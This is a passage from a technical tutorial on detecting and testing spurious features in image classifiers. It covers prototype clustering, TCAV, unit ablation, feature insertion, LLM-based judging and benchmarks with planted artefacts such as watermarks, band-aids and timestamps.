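UNBOX does well for a method with so little access, especially on the transformer, but a high score on the first test does not mean that it finds spurious features well. If a network recognises snorkels by the water around them, an accurate description would mention water and match the class name less well. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this. They did find that water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" in the ResNet-50, and that scenes of people typing triggered "space bar" in the transformer even when the key was not visible.

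A more direct test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match their habitat. A version of UNBOX that also describes the generated pictures in detail produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which correctly identifies the background as the problem. When Carnemolla and colleagues used such descriptions to group the training images and retrained the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training.

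UNBOX has trouble with features that are hard to put into words. It failed on "howler monkey", where many of the training images have dense foliage and the useful cues are subtle textures and shapes. Its results also depend on what the image generator draws. A prompt for a branch may also produce leaves, sky and a bird, and UNBOX then credits the word "branch" with the effect of all of them. Because UNBOX describes a class as a whole, it could easily miss a minority of images, such as the cats in cartons.

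Carnemolla and colleagues warn that a description can sound plausible without matching what the model uses. This could lead a reviewer to accept a spurious feature or remove a valid one. A unit labelled "handwriting" might seem legitimate for cartons, although in this class it partly responds to a watermark. A unit labelled "ruler" might actually respond to fine parallel lines in the skin, and removing it could damage a valid part of the diagnosis. Descriptions help reviewers search through units and decide which to inspect first, but reviewers should check each important description against reference images from the same class and heatmaps of the cluster.

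## Deciding whether the shared feature is spurious

After identifying the feature that a cluster shares, the analyst still has to find out whether the model's output depends on it and whether it should. Neither answer implies the other. The copyright tag, for example, was irrelevant to recognizing horses, but only one of the two classifiers depended on it and needed correcting. Experiments can show whether a model depends on a feature, but judging whether that dependence is acceptable takes knowledge of the subject and of how people will use the model.

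### Other explanations for an atypical cluster

A cluster can also form for reasons other than a spurious feature. The examples below come from ImageNet classes that Dreyer and colleagues examined with PCX. Most appeared as separate prototypes when a class had eight prototypes, but similar images can form an atypical cluster when a class has fewer.

| Explanation | Sign | PCX example |
|---|---|---|
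| Wrong labels | The labelled object is missing, and the images show something with a similar name | Tigers under "tiger cat"; buses under "passenger car", which means a railway carriage |
| Valid but rare subgroup | The labelled object is visible, and the most relevant concepts belong to it | Fireboats that are not spraying water |
| Poor image quality | The whole image is blurred or has a low resolution | Blur under "Windsor tie" and "milk can" |
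| Object cropped out | The object is in the original file but not in the version the network receives | Soldiers with their heads cut off under "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet |
| Spurious feature | The labelled object is visible, but some highly relevant concepts belong to something else | Cats under "carton" |

Some clusters fit more than one row. In the "pickelhaube" class, helmets are missing from some pictures because data augmentation crops training images at random to add variety, but the network had also learned from the cropped pictures. For soldiers whose heads were cropped out, concepts for the uniform had high relevance, while a concept for dome shapes like the helmet had almost none. Three of the eight prototypes for the class also had high relevance on a concept for grey, so the network had apparently learned to associate black-and-white photographs with the class.

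A fault in the data, such as blur, can also be a spurious feature. When Dreyer and colleagues gave VGG-16 a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset, it predicted "Windsor tie", and blur was the concept most relevant to that prediction. An analyst who finds such a fault should therefore still test whether the model depends on it.

In other cases, it is hard to decide whether the shared feature is spurious. One prototype for "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, showed the whole tree instead of the nut. Dreyer and colleagues leave open whether to exclude such images from the training data or to attach a warning to predictions near that prototype.

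### Relevance and the TCAV score

The concept relevance vector is the weakest kind of evidence that the classifier depends on the feature. LRP only divides up the existing class score, so it cannot show what the score would be without the feature. People also misread explanations, as some participants did in the study with the black border.

A somewhat stronger test measures how the class score responds to a small change. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this test as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects images that show a concept, such as cats, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The *concept activation vector* (CAV), written $v$, is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards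 the cat images.

If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns them into the score for class $k$, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that a small step towards "cat" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this is true:

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

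Training on even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images and test whether the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. If the sensitivity to one concept is 0.001 in all 100 images of a class, the score is 1.0, although the concept hardly matters. If the sensitivity to another concept is 5 in 60 images and −0.1 in the other 40, the score is only 0.6. The analyst should therefore look at the sensitivities themselves, and compute them separately for the atypical cluster. Most carton pictures contain no cat, so an average over the whole class mainly describes how the network would respond if a slight trace of a cat were added to a picture without one.

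Another problem is that the CAV may not represent the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested this in *Probing the Probes* with 148 kinds of object. For each, they trained a classifier in the usual way and collected its false positives. They then trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without the object. Although none of its training images contained the object, the second classifier detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

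A concept activation vector (CAV) for "cat" could partly represent sofas and living rooms. One way to check is to sort other images by their similarity to the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV partly represented business clothes.

### Switching off units and the "safe" watermark

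A more direct test is to switch off the units that respond to the feature, by setting their activations to zero, and see how the output changes. Achtibat and colleagues did this with an ImageNet picture that showed a safe and had a watermark across the middle. They ranked the filters in one layer of a VGG-16 by their relevance within the watermark. The top filters responded to white strokes in written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another and recorded the network's confidence in the four most likely classes.

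The watermark filters added to the network's evidence for "safe", but other features were enough for a correct classification. Achtibat and colleagues take this as a sign that the network can also recognise safes without watermarks. However, this result comes from a single picture, and the watermark might matter more where the safe is partly hidden.

The result was different for a picture of a surfer in the class "swimming trunks". When Achtibat and colleagues switched off filters that responded to bare skin, the network's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly.

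Switching off important filters harms almost any prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found that removing the 20 most relevant of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 lowered confidence by 95% on average. To attribute a fall in confidence to one feature, the analyst should therefore also switch off the same number of other filters with similar relevance and compare the results.

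The test can also remove more than the feature being tested. If a unit responds to both the writing on cartons and a watermark, switching it off does not show which of them the network relied on.

An analyst can also suppress directions instead of whole units. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that finds concept directions without labels for the spurious feature and uses gradients to rank them by their effect on the decision. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the important directions only partly matched the annotated gender of the people shown, so an analyst who tested only for gender could have missed part of the problem. Suppressing the top-ranked directions raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points without retraining, which confirms that the model had been using them.

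Removing a single feature from an image makes it easy to underestimate a network's partial reliance on that feature. Suppose a network predicts "safe" whenever it detects either a dial or a watermark. If a picture has both, removing either one alone does not change the prediction. However, the network would still predict "safe" for a picture of a mop with the same watermark.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, handle this by looking for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve it when all other concepts in a fixed vocabulary are removed. In the invented example, the prediction changes only if both the dial and the watermark are removed, and either one alone is enough to preserve it. In some real pictures of ships, "harbour" alone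 was enough to preserve the prediction. Canizales and colleagues point out that sensitivity scores such as TCAV cannot show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient.

### Removing and inserting the feature

Switching off a unit affects every part of the image it responds to. Achtibat and colleagues avoided this in a VGG-16 skin lesion classifier by changing the activations only where the image showed a band-aid. The classifier was trained on the ISIC 2019 dataset, in which colourful band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions.

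They took 25 images with a band-aid and gradually replaced its activations in the last convolutional layer with the average activations from a picture of plain skin:

$$Z(\alpha) = Z + \alpha\, M \circ (\bar{Z}_{\text{skin}} - Z)$$

Here $Z$ contains the original activations, and the mask $M$ is 1 at the positions of the band-aid and 0 elsewhere. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, skin gradually replaces the band-aid. This lowered the average score for ordinary moles, which are benign, and the relevance of the channels that respond to band-aids. It sometimes changed the predicted class.

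Achtibat and colleagues also did the reverse, copying band-aid activations into 160 randomly chosen images without band-aids. The score rose most for ordinary moles and fell most for melanoma. This shift is dangerous because a band-aid could lead the classifier to call a cancer benign.

The two experiments support each other. Inserting a band-aid can cover part of the lesion, so the lower melanoma score might result from hiding evidence of melanoma. But that would not explain why replacing a band-aid with skin lowers the score for ordinary moles.

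The layer matters too. In one example image, inserting the band-aid had a stronger effect the closer to the input Achtibat and colleagues did it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, offer a likely explanation. They compare an image with a copy from which they have removed a cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they take the activations at the cue's position from the edited copy and put them into the original. They then calculate how much of the cue's effect this undoes:

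$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $z_c(x)$ is the original score for the predicted class, $z_c(x^{\setminus q})$ is the score for the edited image, and $z_{l,c}$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If editing the image lowers the score by 4 points and the replacement lowers it by 3, then $W_l$ is 0.75.

Wang and Lu found that information about the cue gradually spreads to other positions, and that in late layers a local replacement no longer undoes most of the cue's effect. A small effect from a replacement in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the feature. For the same reason, the band-aid results from the last convolutional layer may understate how much the classifier depended on band-aids.

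Editing the image itself avoids this problem, because the network processes the edited image from the start. It is the strongest of these tests if the edit changes only the feature in question. The effect is $z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})$, the denominator of the fraction above. Wang and Lu stress that this effect can be large even if the predicted class stays the same. They discard image pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content substantially or left conspicuous traces.

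Cropping gave a clear result in the black-border study. One network relied on the border, and removing it from the images that participants saw from that network lowered the class score by 31.2% on average and by at least 20% for every image. For the other network, the average change was 0.3%.

Removing a feature shows how much the model relies on it in images that have it. Inserting the feature into other images is just as informative, because it shows whether the feature could mislead the model there. Pahde and colleagues suggest using heatmaps to cut out an artefact and pasting it onto clean images to measure the model's sensitivity to it. Similarly, in the earlier test, adding a copyright tag to an image of a sports car made the model classify it as a "horse".

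### Why no statistic can decide what is legitimate

All these tests can give the same result for a valid feature as for a spurious one. Removing the cardboard edges from a picture of a carton would lower the score, even though those edges are a valid feature. Correlation with the label does not distinguish valid features from spurious ones either, because both are correlated with it.

Whether a shared feature is spurious can depend on the class, as with the filter that responds to whiskers for "puma" but to a watermark for "safe". It can also depend on how the model is used. A classifier that recognises boats by the water underneath may do well on a harbour camera, where every boat is afloat, and fail in a boatyard. Testing it on pictures of boats on land would show how much accuracy it loses there, but someone has to decide whether such pictures matter for the intended use.

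In medicine, this decision often requires a specialist. For example, pacemakers appear more often in chest radiographs of patients with an enlarged heart than in those of healthy patients. A pacemaker is evidence of past treatment, but it doesn't enlarge the heart, and a model that relies on it could miss the condition in untreated patients.

A doctor may accept a pattern that the network rarely uses, so Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and domain experts examine atypical behaviour together.

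Sometimes an expert cannot simply call a feature valid or spurious, because the network uses the same internal representation for a valid feature and an invalid one. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a network that may confuse colour patterns indicating a skin lesion with natural variation in skin tone. The expert could then accept part of what the representation encodes and reject the rest.

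Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of confirmation bias when people interpret a direction they named themselves. A sensible precaution is to show the expert the reference images and heatmaps before revealing the analyst's label for the feature.

### Language models as judges

An expert cannot review hundreds of concepts for every class, so researchers have tried to automate the judgement. Canizales and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a multimodal model from Google, label each concept in their vocabulary as relevant or irrelevant to the class. They used the labels to rate explanations for five image classifiers, covering photographs of animals and objects as well as satellite images. An explanation counted as fully plausible if every concept present in the image was relevant and every concept absent from it was irrelevant.

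Plausible explanations outnumbered implausible ones, but many were only partly plausible. The classifiers often combined relevant concepts with context, such as water in pictures of ships. Some common explanations made little sense. For satellite images of annual crops, they included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage".

The language model's judgment is useful only if the word it judges describes what the classifier responds to. Canizales and colleagues get these words by using a linear map to translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation, so a strange word may come from a poor map rather than from strange reasoning by the classifier. They suggest that poor maps may be why the VGG networks had the least plausible explanations.

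The verdict also depends on how the prompt defines "spurious". The GPT-3.5-turbo prompt in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) defines a concept as spurious if it is not a physical or anatomical attribute of the object itself, or if it correlates with the label only through a bias in the dataset. This definition works for birds and their backgrounds. In dermatology, the first condition could label inflamed skin around a lesion as spurious because it is not part of the lesion, even though it may interest a doctor.

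In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), people specify which features should matter for each class, and a vision-language model saves them labour by comparing these specifications with explanations of individual predictions. A language model can also reasonably sort concepts so that experts see the doubtful ones first, but in a medical application its label should not be the final decision.

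### What would settle the case of the cats in cartons

For the cats in cartons, the only evidence so far that the network depends on the cats is the relevance of the cat concepts, which is the weakest kind of evidence. The network might be equally confident from the cardboard alone, just as it could recognise the safe without the watermark filters.

Three edits would complete the case:

| Edit | Result that would indicate dependence on the cat |
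|---|---|
| Replace the cat with another object of the same size, such as a folded towel | The "carton" score falls |
| Paste a cat into ordinary carton pictures, and a towel into copies of them | The score is higher with the cat than with the towel |
| Replace the carton with a cushion, then remove the cat as well | The score falls when the cat goes |

The towel replaces the cat because erasing the cat would expose more cardboard, which could raise the "carton" score and hide the effect of losing the cat. Using several different objects would be better still, in case the network has learned something about towels. The analyst should make the edits on many images and report the average change in the score and how often the predicted class changes.

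The score for "carton" should also be measured before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Adding a cat also raises the scores for ImageNet's cat classes, which can lower the probability of "carton" even when its own score rises. Suppose an ordinary picture scores 8 for "carton" and 4 for "tiger cat". If these were the only classes, the probability of "carton" would be 98%. If pasting in a cat raises the scores to 9 and 10, that probability drops to 27%.

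Deciding whether the network should use the cat is much easier. An empty carton is still a carton, and cats also sit in baskets and on sofas, so a non-specialist can tell that the feature is spurious. If the edits had no effect, the pictures would be a valid but unusual subgroup, and the network would need no correction for the cat.

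## Spurious features that look typical

The cats in cartons stood out because few carton images contain a cat. If most images of a class contain an artefact and the classifier relies on it, the typical predictions use the artefact, and the atypical ones may be for images without it.

Suppose that 95% of the 1,300 images in a class have a watermark. The watermark concept has an average relevance of 0.30 in these images and zero in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. A single prototype for the whole class then has a watermark relevance of 0.285, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The table shows how many standard deviations an average image of each group lies from the prototype on this concept, for different shares of watermarked images.

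| Share of images with the watermark | Distance of an image with it | Distance of an image without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 3.5 |

If the watermark were the only difference between the images, an analyst who flagged the most unusual 5% would get almost exactly the 65 images without it. These are the images on which the classifier behaves best. They also look unremarkable, since they share only a missing watermark, and people rarely notice what is missing. Adding a second prototype would not help the outlier search, because both groups would then count as typical.

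However, the watermark entry of the difference vector averages −0.285 over the flagged images, so the analyst should look at reference images for the most underused concepts as well as the most overused ones.

### The watermark in the "carton" class

The "carton" class, where Dreyer and colleagues found the cats through an outlier search, also has a spurious feature that looks typical. When they examined the single prototype for the class, the most relevant concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture. It is so faint that they recommend viewing their example on a screen. They found the watermark only because they also examined what the ordinary predictions relied on.

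With eight prototypes per class, the watermark is visible in the example images of one "bucket" prototype as well as one "carton" prototype.

*Mark My Words* (2023) cites an earlier finding that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images lowered networks' performance by 10.6% on average. The paper also tested the class scores of 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Some scores distinguished well between pictures with and without Chinese watermarks, and some classes scored higher when the watermark was absent.

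### Noise in heart recordings and tubes in endoscopy images

Pahde and colleagues deliberately added a dominant artefact to electrocardiograms rather than images. They used PTB-XL, a collection of 21,837 ten-second recordings with twelve leads each. In half of the recordings in the class "left ventricular hypertrophy", a thickening of the heart muscle, they replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value.

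The trained network relied on this noise. Adding it to every test recording made the network wrongly diagnose hypertrophy in 43% of the recordings without that label, compared with almost none before. Overall accuracy across the 23 conditions fell only from 96% to 94%, so it barely reflected the fault.

When applied to the relevance in an inner layer, SpRAy grouped the noisy recordings together, but inside the main body of the class. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the high share of noisy recordings made the behaviour too dominant to appear as an outlier. PCX assigned the noise its own prototype, which covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share that contained noise. An analyst who looked only at low-likelihood predictions would have missed it.

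The endoscopy images come from HyperKvasir, a set of 10,662 pictures of the digestive tract. An insertion tube appears in some of them, mostly in those without disease. When Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to a VGG-16's predictions of "no disease", the images with tubes formed a coherent group but not an outlying one. PCX produced a prototype whose example images all show the tube. However, none of the concepts listed for that prototype related to tubes, so only someone who looked at the images would have noticed the tube.

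### Which method found which artefact

Pahde and colleagues also clustered units instead of images, treating two units as similar if they are relevant to the same predictions. The table compares this method with PCX and with SpRAy applied to inner-layer relevance. Where the first column gives a percentage, the researchers planted the artefact in that share of the class's images; the other artefacts were already in the data. A dash means they report no result.

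| Artefact and class | Network | SpRAy | Clustering of units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ventricular hypertrophy (50%) | XResNet-50 | Group, not an outlier | Outlying group | Own prototype |
| Insertion tube, no disease | VGG-16 | Group, not an outlier | Group, not an outlier | Own prototype, but no tube concept |
| Timestamp, disease (10%) | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | Coherent group | Own prototype |
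| Timestamp, disease (10%) | Vision transformer | – | – | **Missed** |
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | VGG-16 | Outlying group | Outlying group | **No clear prototype** |
| Brightness, enlarged heart (10%) | VGG-16 | Outlying group | **Missed** | Own prototype, concepts hard to interpret |
| Brightness, enlarged heart (10%) | Vision transformer | Clear group | **Missed** | Own prototype |
| Microscope circle, melanoma (20%) | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | Outlying group | Own prototype |
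| Ruler, melanoma | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | Outlying group | – |
| Band-aid, ordinary mole | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | Outlying group | – |
| Reflection, benign keratosis | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | Outlying group | – |
| Skin marker, benign keratosis | ResNet-50 | Outlying group | – | – |

The planted artefacts that affected 10% or 20% of a class formed clear groups in SpRAy in every case with a result, but the one that affected 50% did not stand out. This fits the calculation above, though the 50% case also used a different kind of data and network.

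PCX probably missed the pacemaker because the model relied on it across the whole class. One unit of the VGG-16 seems to respond to artefacts such as pacemakers, and it had high relevance in most of the prototypes. Comparing prototypes revealed the cats in cartons, but it cannot single out a concept that matters to nearly all of them, so the analyst also has to look at the concepts the prototypes share.

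Clustering the units failed to detect the brightness feature because no group of units was distinct from the rest, and the units involved are hard to interpret. SpRAy does not require interpreting units, and the brightened radiographs are easier to recognise side by side.

In the remaining failure, PCX on the transformer missed the timestamp planted in HyperKvasir. This is easy to overlook because the appendix names the wrong artefact, saying that PCX revealed no prototype focused on "the brightness". The researchers brightened only chest radiographs, and the caption of the corresponding figure confirms that the HyperKvasir artefact was a timestamp.

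PCX missed the timestamp in the transformer, whose prototypes differed in medically valid features instead. The miss was serious, because when Pahde and colleagues added the timestamp to every test image, the transformer's accuracy fell from 93% to 42%, and it classified 70% of the healthy images as diseased. The ResNet-50, in which PCX did find the timestamp, made that mistake on 48%. Pahde and colleagues warn that the units they analysed in the transformer are hard to interpret, because both positive and negative activations can carry meaning.

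They conclude that the methods together detected every artefact considered. This is true if an artefact counts as detected when any method found it in any network, but they report no successful detection of the timestamp in the transformer.

### Treating the outliers as the unaffected images

If a spurious feature dominates a class, the images far from the class centre are the ones without it, and comparing them with the other images could reveal the feature. Li, Liu and colleagues use this idea in *Let Samples Speak* (2025) to correct classifiers when the spurious feature is unknown. They assume that a network relies most on the features that are easiest to learn, so it becomes biased when the spurious feature is stronger than the valid one.

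Their theory covers two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. They describe each image as

$$x = (Ba,\; y,\; \delta)$$

where $a$ is the spurious feature, also 1 or −1, and $B \ge 1$ is its strength. The second entry is the valid feature, and $\delta$ is random noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, which is greater than 0.5. The average image of class $y$, its centroid, is then

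$$C_y = ((2\rho - 1)By,\; y,\; 0)$$

For each image, Li and colleagues subtract the squared distance to the other class's centroid from the squared distance to its own:

$$d(x) = \lVert x - C_y \rVert^2 - \lVert x - C_{-y} \rVert^2$$

The two centroids are mirror images, so this simplifies to

$$d(x) = -4\left(1 + (2\rho-1)B^2\,ay\right)$$

In the majority, $a$ equals $y$, so $ay = 1$ and $d$ is always negative. In the minority, $ay = -1$, and $d$ is positive if $(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$. This is the condition of their first theorem, which they write as $1-(2\rho-1)^2B^4 < 0$. When it holds, the sign of $d$ separates the two groups perfectly, and minority images lie closer to the centroid of the wrong class than to the centroid of their own.

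The condition is easiest to meet when the artefact is common. A strength of 1.06 is enough if the artefact agrees with the label in 95% of images, but the strength has to exceed 2.23 if it agrees in only 60%. The method should therefore work best for common artefacts, which are also the ones for which an ordinary search for outliers is most misleading.

A second theorem shows that averaging each group separately and taking the midpoint of the two averages removes the bias from the centroid. The spurious entries, $B$ and $-B$, cancel, and the valid feature remains. Li and colleagues rescale the network's features so that images move towards these corrected centroids, then train a new final layer on equal numbers of images from both groups.

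They tested this on three image datasets and two text datasets. The spurious feature is the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, where the task is about hair colour, and includes medical devices in the CheXpert chest radiographs. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether a comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is whether it mentions groups such as Muslims or women. The table also includes Group DRO, a training method that needs spurious-feature labels.

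| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Li and colleagues | Group DRO | Overall accuracy, ordinary training | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 89.8% | 81.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% | 92.3% | 87.2% |

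Worst-group accuracy rose on every dataset, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 to 7.8 points. Much of the gain came from the groups. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random groups on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%.

These results are indirect evidence that the distance detects minority images, since they measure how well the corrected classifier performs and not how many of those images the distance identified. The datasets also have only two or three classes. In ImageNet, a carton without a watermark might not resemble any other class, and the images closest to a wrong centroid may be cartons that look like crates. Mislabelled images would also lie near the wrong centroid. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker biases.

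An analyst can still use the distance as an extra check. If the images nearest to another class's centroid are correctly labeled and show their object clearly, it is worth looking for a feature that the rest of the class has and these images lack.

### Inspecting every prototype

A more direct remedy is to examine the prototypes, including the one that covers most of the class. Dreyer and colleagues recommend doing this alongside the search for outliers. It takes more time, because someone has to review every class even when nothing looks unusual. But once people have checked a prototype, software can assign new predictions to it and report the reviewers' conclusions about it.

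The analyst should look at both the example images and the most relevant concepts. The insertion tube was visible only in the images, while a faint watermark is easier to recognise from the concept. Comparing the prototype with pictures of the same object from another source also helps, because if every training picture of a boat shows water, the water will not look out of place within the class.

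### Searching for unusual concepts

A unit that detects watermarks can be unusual among the units of a network that recognises objects, even if nearly every image of a class contains the watermark. Some methods therefore look for outliers among units, counting each unit once however many images activate it.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, compare units by how they respond to each other's favourite images. For each unit, they divide a dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that activates the unit most. They then average the activations of both units on these images. Suppose unit A averages 10 on its own images and 8 on B's, and B averages 10 on its own and 8 on A's. This gives two vectors, (10, 8) for A's images and (8, 10) for B's, and the distance depends on the angle $\theta$ between them:

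$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \cos\theta}{2}}$$

Here the distance is 0.11. If neither unit responded to the other's images, the vectors would be (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the distance would be 0.71.

When applied to the class outputs of a ResNet-18, the method places "Siberian husky" very close to "Alaskan malamute", a similar breed. It also places "broom" close to "safe", although the objects look nothing alike. Four of the images that strongly activated both outputs had watermarks. An unexpected similarity can also be harmless, as with "zebra" and "lionfish", which are close because both animals have stripes.

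A standard outlier detector applied to the distances can find suspicious units without a list of expected similarities. Bykov and colleagues found that outlying units often encode unwanted concepts, but some encode useful concepts that are unique. The method can also generate synthetic images that activate each unit, which helps when the training data are unavailable. One unit in a CLIP model responds to Star Wars, but this is not apparent from the ImageNet images that activate it most, because ImageNet lacks suitable images. The distance is less informative for units that respond to several things, since it averages over them.

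Pahde and colleagues clustered units by relevance. Their method uses the same table of numbers as SpRAy, with one row per image and one column per unit, but compares columns instead of rows, using cosine distance. They found a bluish tint in melanoma images and white hairs or lines in pictures of ordinary moles. They also found that the network used exactly the same ruler units for melanoma and benign keratosis.

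However, this method can have the same blind spot. Suppose a cardboard unit has the same relevance in every carton image, while a watermark unit has constant relevance in 95% of them and none in the rest. The cosine similarity of the two columns is $\sqrt{0.95}$, or 0.97, so the units look almost alike. If the watermark unit were relevant in only 5% of the images, the similarity would be 0.22. DORA is less prone to this problem if it draws its images from the whole dataset, where the watermark and the cardboard appear in different pictures.

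A further option is to search for directions along which the images of a class vary. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They multiply each activation in the last layer before the output by its weight for the class, which gives the same numbers as Input×Gradient at that layer. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions of variation within the class. The class score is the sum of the components' contributions $\alpha_l$ and a constant:

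$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the software starts from a plain grey image and changes it to increase the component's contribution. It keeps the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class most confidently. For each one, a person then looks at the generated image, the five training images with the largest contributions, and heatmaps for all six. The component counts as spurious if the generated image mainly shows something other than the class object, the training images consistently show the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fall outside the object.

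This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. The procedure needs a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because the images generated for an ordinary network would look like noise. But the findings carried over to ordinary networks. Several of them classified pictures of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird" and pictures of graffiti as "freight car".

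A binary feature has a variance proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of images that contain it, so a feature found in 95% of images varies as much as one found in 5%. If the feature raises the class score, the training images with the largest contributions are those that contain it, even when it is common. An analyst would therefore see the watermarked pictures, whereas an outlier search would present the clean ones. As $p$ approaches 100%, the variance approaches zero and the feature's contribution becomes part of the constant term.

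The average contribution is more useful for finding a spurious feature that appears in nearly every image of a class, because such a feature raises the average directly. Averaging can miss less common features. Salient ImageNet, an earlier project that Neuhaus and colleagues use for comparison, ranked the units of each class by average contribution and inspected the top five. In the "hummingbird" class, these five units showed similar groups of images, and none represented the feeder, which is fully visible in only 15% of the training images. The centre of a single PCX prototype provides the same kind of ranking, which revealed the carton watermark.

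## How reliably the check finds planted features

Researchers can count the spurious features that a search misses only if they already know what those features are, so they plant one. For example, they add a tag to the training images of one class, or select images so that one kind of background appears mostly with one class. They train a network on these images, confirm that it relies on the planted feature, and then test whether a method, or a person using it, finds the feature.

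Researchers need to confirm that a network relies on a planted feature because it may not use the feature at all, in which case a method that reports nothing is right. Two of the digit classifiers in the earlier experiment by Anders and colleagues did not use colour, for example. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) test for reliance with a spurious score. They add the feature to images that lack it and that the network assigns to other classes. The score is the fraction of these images that move to the class that had the feature in training. If adding a hospital tag moves 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. They treat a network as relying on a feature if the score is above 0.85, and as clean if it is below 0.1 for every class and every feature tested. Delzer and Bender instead measure accuracy on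 test images in which the feature does not match the class.

### How well SpRAy separated the planted groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in nine settings, using five datasets. One is the tissue data from two hospitals described earlier. The others are:

- Squares: computer-generated pictures of a small red square. The class is the brightness of the square, and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
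- CelebA Smiling: celebrity faces, smiling or not. Every picture has a watermark, and the spurious feature is how opaque it is.
- CelebA Blond: the same faces, with hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious feature.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The valid criterion is the number of cell layers, but follicles at the later stage are also mostly larger.

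All of these datasets except Follicles have a symmetric and an asymmetric version, built like those of the tissue data. Each version has 1,000 images, with ten in every rare group, eight of them for training. Follicles has 1,507 images and a natural correlation, which the researchers left unchanged.

The researchers used SpRAy to split each class by the value of the spurious feature. As in the previous section's watermark example, the small cluster should contain the exceptions to the correlation. The table shows how well the split worked. The last column is calculated from the cluster sizes and accuracies in the paper, and a dash means the researchers obtained no usable cluster.

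| Setting | Network's worst-group accuracy | Rare group | Images in the group | Images in the cluster | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | Not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
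| | | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | Smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | – | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | Both rare groups | 10 each | – | – |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | Blond men | 10 | – | – |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2% | Healthy, second hospital | 10 | – | – |
| | | Metastases, first hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1% | Metastases, second hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
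| Follicles | 48.1% | Earlier stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| | | Later stage, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

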